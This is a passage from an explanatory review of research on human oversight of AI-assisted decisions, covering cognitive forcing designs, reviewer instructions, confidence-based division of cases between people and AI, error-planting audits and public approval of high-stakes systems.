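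Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test. Their 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer before seeing it. Those who answered first could then change their answer. These last three designs are called cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, automatic judgement.

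| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced deference, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the averages imply that people using the forcing designs did about five points worse when it was right. Reviewers therefore seem to have rejected a larger share of both wrong outputs (*c*) and right outputs (*w*). The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may work no better than a 30-second wait.

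People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The forcing designs were only slightly less popular than the simpler ones, scoring 3.6 out of 5 against 3.8 for willingness to use the system often, but participants found them significantly more complex. Staff who dislike a forcing step may get round it by entering an arbitrary first answer. On the full task, which included picking the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

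Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

People may also stick to their first answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When a second person judged the same kind of case independently, that person sided with the AI 71% of the time. Using a second person as a tiebreaker raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points across the ten datasets, and the tiebreaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for the disagreements, but nobody would recheck cases where the first doctor and the AI had made the same mistake.

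### Choosing and instructing reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment behind the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that people correct less when correcting takes extra work. The 2,784 participants saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure an AI had supposedly extracted, and either accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether participants had to type the correct value after flagging an error, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

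Having to type a correction led participants to flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors (lower *c*) but also rejected fewer correct figures (lower *w*). In the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues report accuracy of 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared after they adjusted for participants' characteristics. With a system that is seldom wrong, the fall in *w* would affect accuracy more, so the requirement could raise accuracy while letting more of the system's errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no extra effort.

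Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, but the pattern of mistakes suggests that a larger one might not have helped much, because money gives reviewers a reason to look harder but doesn't teach them the reporting rules. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules.

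Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, and something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The Greek teachers distrusted AI grading and still corrected less of its harshness, so distrust alone does not qualify someone to review. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers, which also avoids leaving the work to enthusiasts.

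Reviewers also need to know what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted clear responsibilities and information about where the AI was weak, and they felt better about concentrating on borderline cases. These small workshops studied people's experience and did not test whether such instructions improve accuracy.

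What an institution tells reviewers about the error rate may also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed drafts for wrong figures. The model looked up about seven fewer figures when it was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true share was 30%. People may react differently, but a vendor's optimistic accuracy claim could plausibly have the same effect on them.

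### Dividing cases between people and AI

Some cases may be better decided without a reviewer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a method for finding them. The method requires an AI with calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely to be true are true. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one-half and "false" when *x* is below. Its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

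Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see *x* and then decide for themselves. For the best accuracy, the AI should decide alone when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and a person should decide the rest. Researchers can measure *V* directly, without having to explain why people trust or ignore the AI. The method does assume that people respond only to the probability, however the system words it.

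The researchers first had 1,501 people check 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gave of each statement being true. When the AI put the probability at 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, which was better than following the AI. At 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to follow it. The best policy was to automate cases with probabilities below 33% or above 69%.

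The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see about each case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No individual probability | 74.7% |
| People in every case | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| People in every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
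| People in every case | No individual probability | 68.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people scored 2.6 points higher than having the AI assist a person on every case. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly better than people did with its help. When people decided only the remaining cases, showing them the AI's probability added almost nothing to the score.

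People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely. The X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists supported a similar division of labour, although the radiologists' main fault was giving the AI too little weight.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access that classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. They assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

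Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. This may be because the second system's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

The method leaves nobody to catch the AI's confident mistakes as they happen, a drawback that overall accuracy does not show. Fact-checking also treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad and involves no right to a hearing. By contrast, a European bank that automated refusals when its AI was confident would have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, and a Californian insurer could not automate medical refusals at all.

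### Recording and auditing

Agencies often require a written reason for an override but none for agreement. Kentucky did this with its judges and ICE with its officers. Green reports that Allegheny County, which uses a tool to screen child abuse and neglect reports, also requires a supervisor's approval for an override. He says researchers should still evaluate such rules. The rules are likely to make agreeing the easier choice, as the typing requirement in the greenhouse gas experiment shows.

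Asking reviewers for a reason when they agree would remove that advantage. Someone who had to justify thousands of approvals would soon paste the same sentence into each one, so an agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases. The evidence for this is indirect, and a good reason doesn't prove that the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't prove that their review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced programs with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. They ran general checks that could not have exposed the defects, and some misread evidence of them.

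Planting known errors measures detection more directly, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Litvak (2026) used this method on AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and Litvak had created the other seven by removing information. Human reviewers may also find it easier to spot a wrong statement in a file than a missing document.

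Litvak did not count false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. An agency testing its own staff would need to include correct decisions, or it would learn *c* but not *w*. It would also have to withdraw the planted decisions before they affected anyone.

Auditors can recheck ordinary decisions instead of planting errors, provided they include approvals. Suppose a reviewer overrides 58 of 1,000 decisions. That override rate, 5.8%, is not enough to calculate *c* or *w*, so auditors recheck the overrides and a random sample of the approvals. They find that 20 of the overrides were right and estimate that about 30 of the 942 approvals were wrong. The system therefore made about 50 errors, of which the reviewer caught 20, so *c* is about 40%. The reviewer also reversed 38 of about 950 correct decisions, so *w* is about 4%.

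*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food assistance payments. Even when an AI caught every error it was capable of detecting, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, compared with 27 when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

Published override rates let outsiders look for inconsistency, as the transplant dashboard does for organ procurement organisations. The rates are most useful for comparing reviewers who draw cases from the same pool. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities.

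### Institutional oversight

Even an excellent reviewer cannot make it right to use a system that should not have been adopted. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes system and their plans for reviewing it before they use it.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report. The agency must first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", as Green believes police facial recognition does. It then considers how much individual discretion the decision requires and how far open, rigorous testing has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can play the main role in the decision. For cases between these two, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm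 improves it.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to use reviewers must also show that they can do the job. He suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use the system, followed by monitoring once it is running. He would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve departments' surveillance technology after a public report and meeting. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded. This would address lent authority by making leaders answer for choosing the system, a responsibility they can less easily shift to the employee who signs each decision.

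The experiments could be expensive for a small county. Green would require them only for high-stakes uses, and he points out that tests with members of the public are quick. But these tests may not predict how a judge or doctor will behave.

If a new system is better than current practice, people suffer avoidable mistakes while the agency waits for approval. Updates further complicate approval. ICE used 19 versions of its scoring between 2012 and 2016. A public vote on each would have slowed useful corrections, but a single vote on the first would have missed the later changes that made release from detention harder.

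Political capture is a more basic problem, because the approving body may want the harmful result. A council can approve a tool that mainly affects people with little political influence, and vendors and police departments can lobby for it. Green describes how 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to prohibit certain uses of AI in the AI Act, but the European Commission's proposal allowed most of them. He calls strong public participation an open challenge. Public approval would also give a bad system authority, perhaps more than an employee's signature does.

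### How the remedies conflict

Making overrides harder can reduce inconsistency while increasing deference. In the earlier example, two reviewers split 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The first corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions, while the second corrects 20% and wrongly reverses 7%. The agency then requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, and each reviewer corrects half as many errors and wrongly reverses half as many correct decisions as before.

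| | No review | Free overrides | Harder overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors corrected | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Total errors remaining | 50 | 68 | 59 |
| Total harm, if each system error left in place counts as 10 and each new error as 1 | 500 | 338 | 419 |

The new rule lowers the number of errors from 68 to 59 and halves the gap between the two reviewers' override rates. If all errors are equally harmful, the rule is an improvement, though no review would be better still. But if the system's errors are wrongful detentions and the reviewers' errors are extra interviews, the rule makes things worse, because it leaves ten more people wrongly detained.

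The agency would do better to find out which reviewer is which. If the first reviewer handled all 1,000 decisions, about 30 errors would remain and the total harm would be about 210. Telling the reviewers apart requires an audit of each one's approvals and overrides, which costs more than adding a box to a form.

Publishing those audits would create another conflict. Defendants have a strong interest in knowing whether one judge overrules the risk score far more often than another. But the elected judges who briefly followed more detention recommendations before a vote show that public attention can change judges' decisions. A court could publish figures only for the whole courthouse and give each judge's results to an independent auditor. This would reduce the pressure on judges, but defendants would not know how their own judge compares.

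Explanations can help a reviewer find a mistake or persuade them that there isn't one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so speed and satisfaction would have been misleading measures of its success.

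*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. An insurance reviewer can quickly check an explanation that points to a particular test result in the patient's file, but a fluent paragraph about why the treatment was unnecessary may take as long to check as the whole claim. An insurer could test its explanations by attaching them to half of a set of planted errors. If reviewers catch fewer errors in that half, the explanations are making them more deferential.
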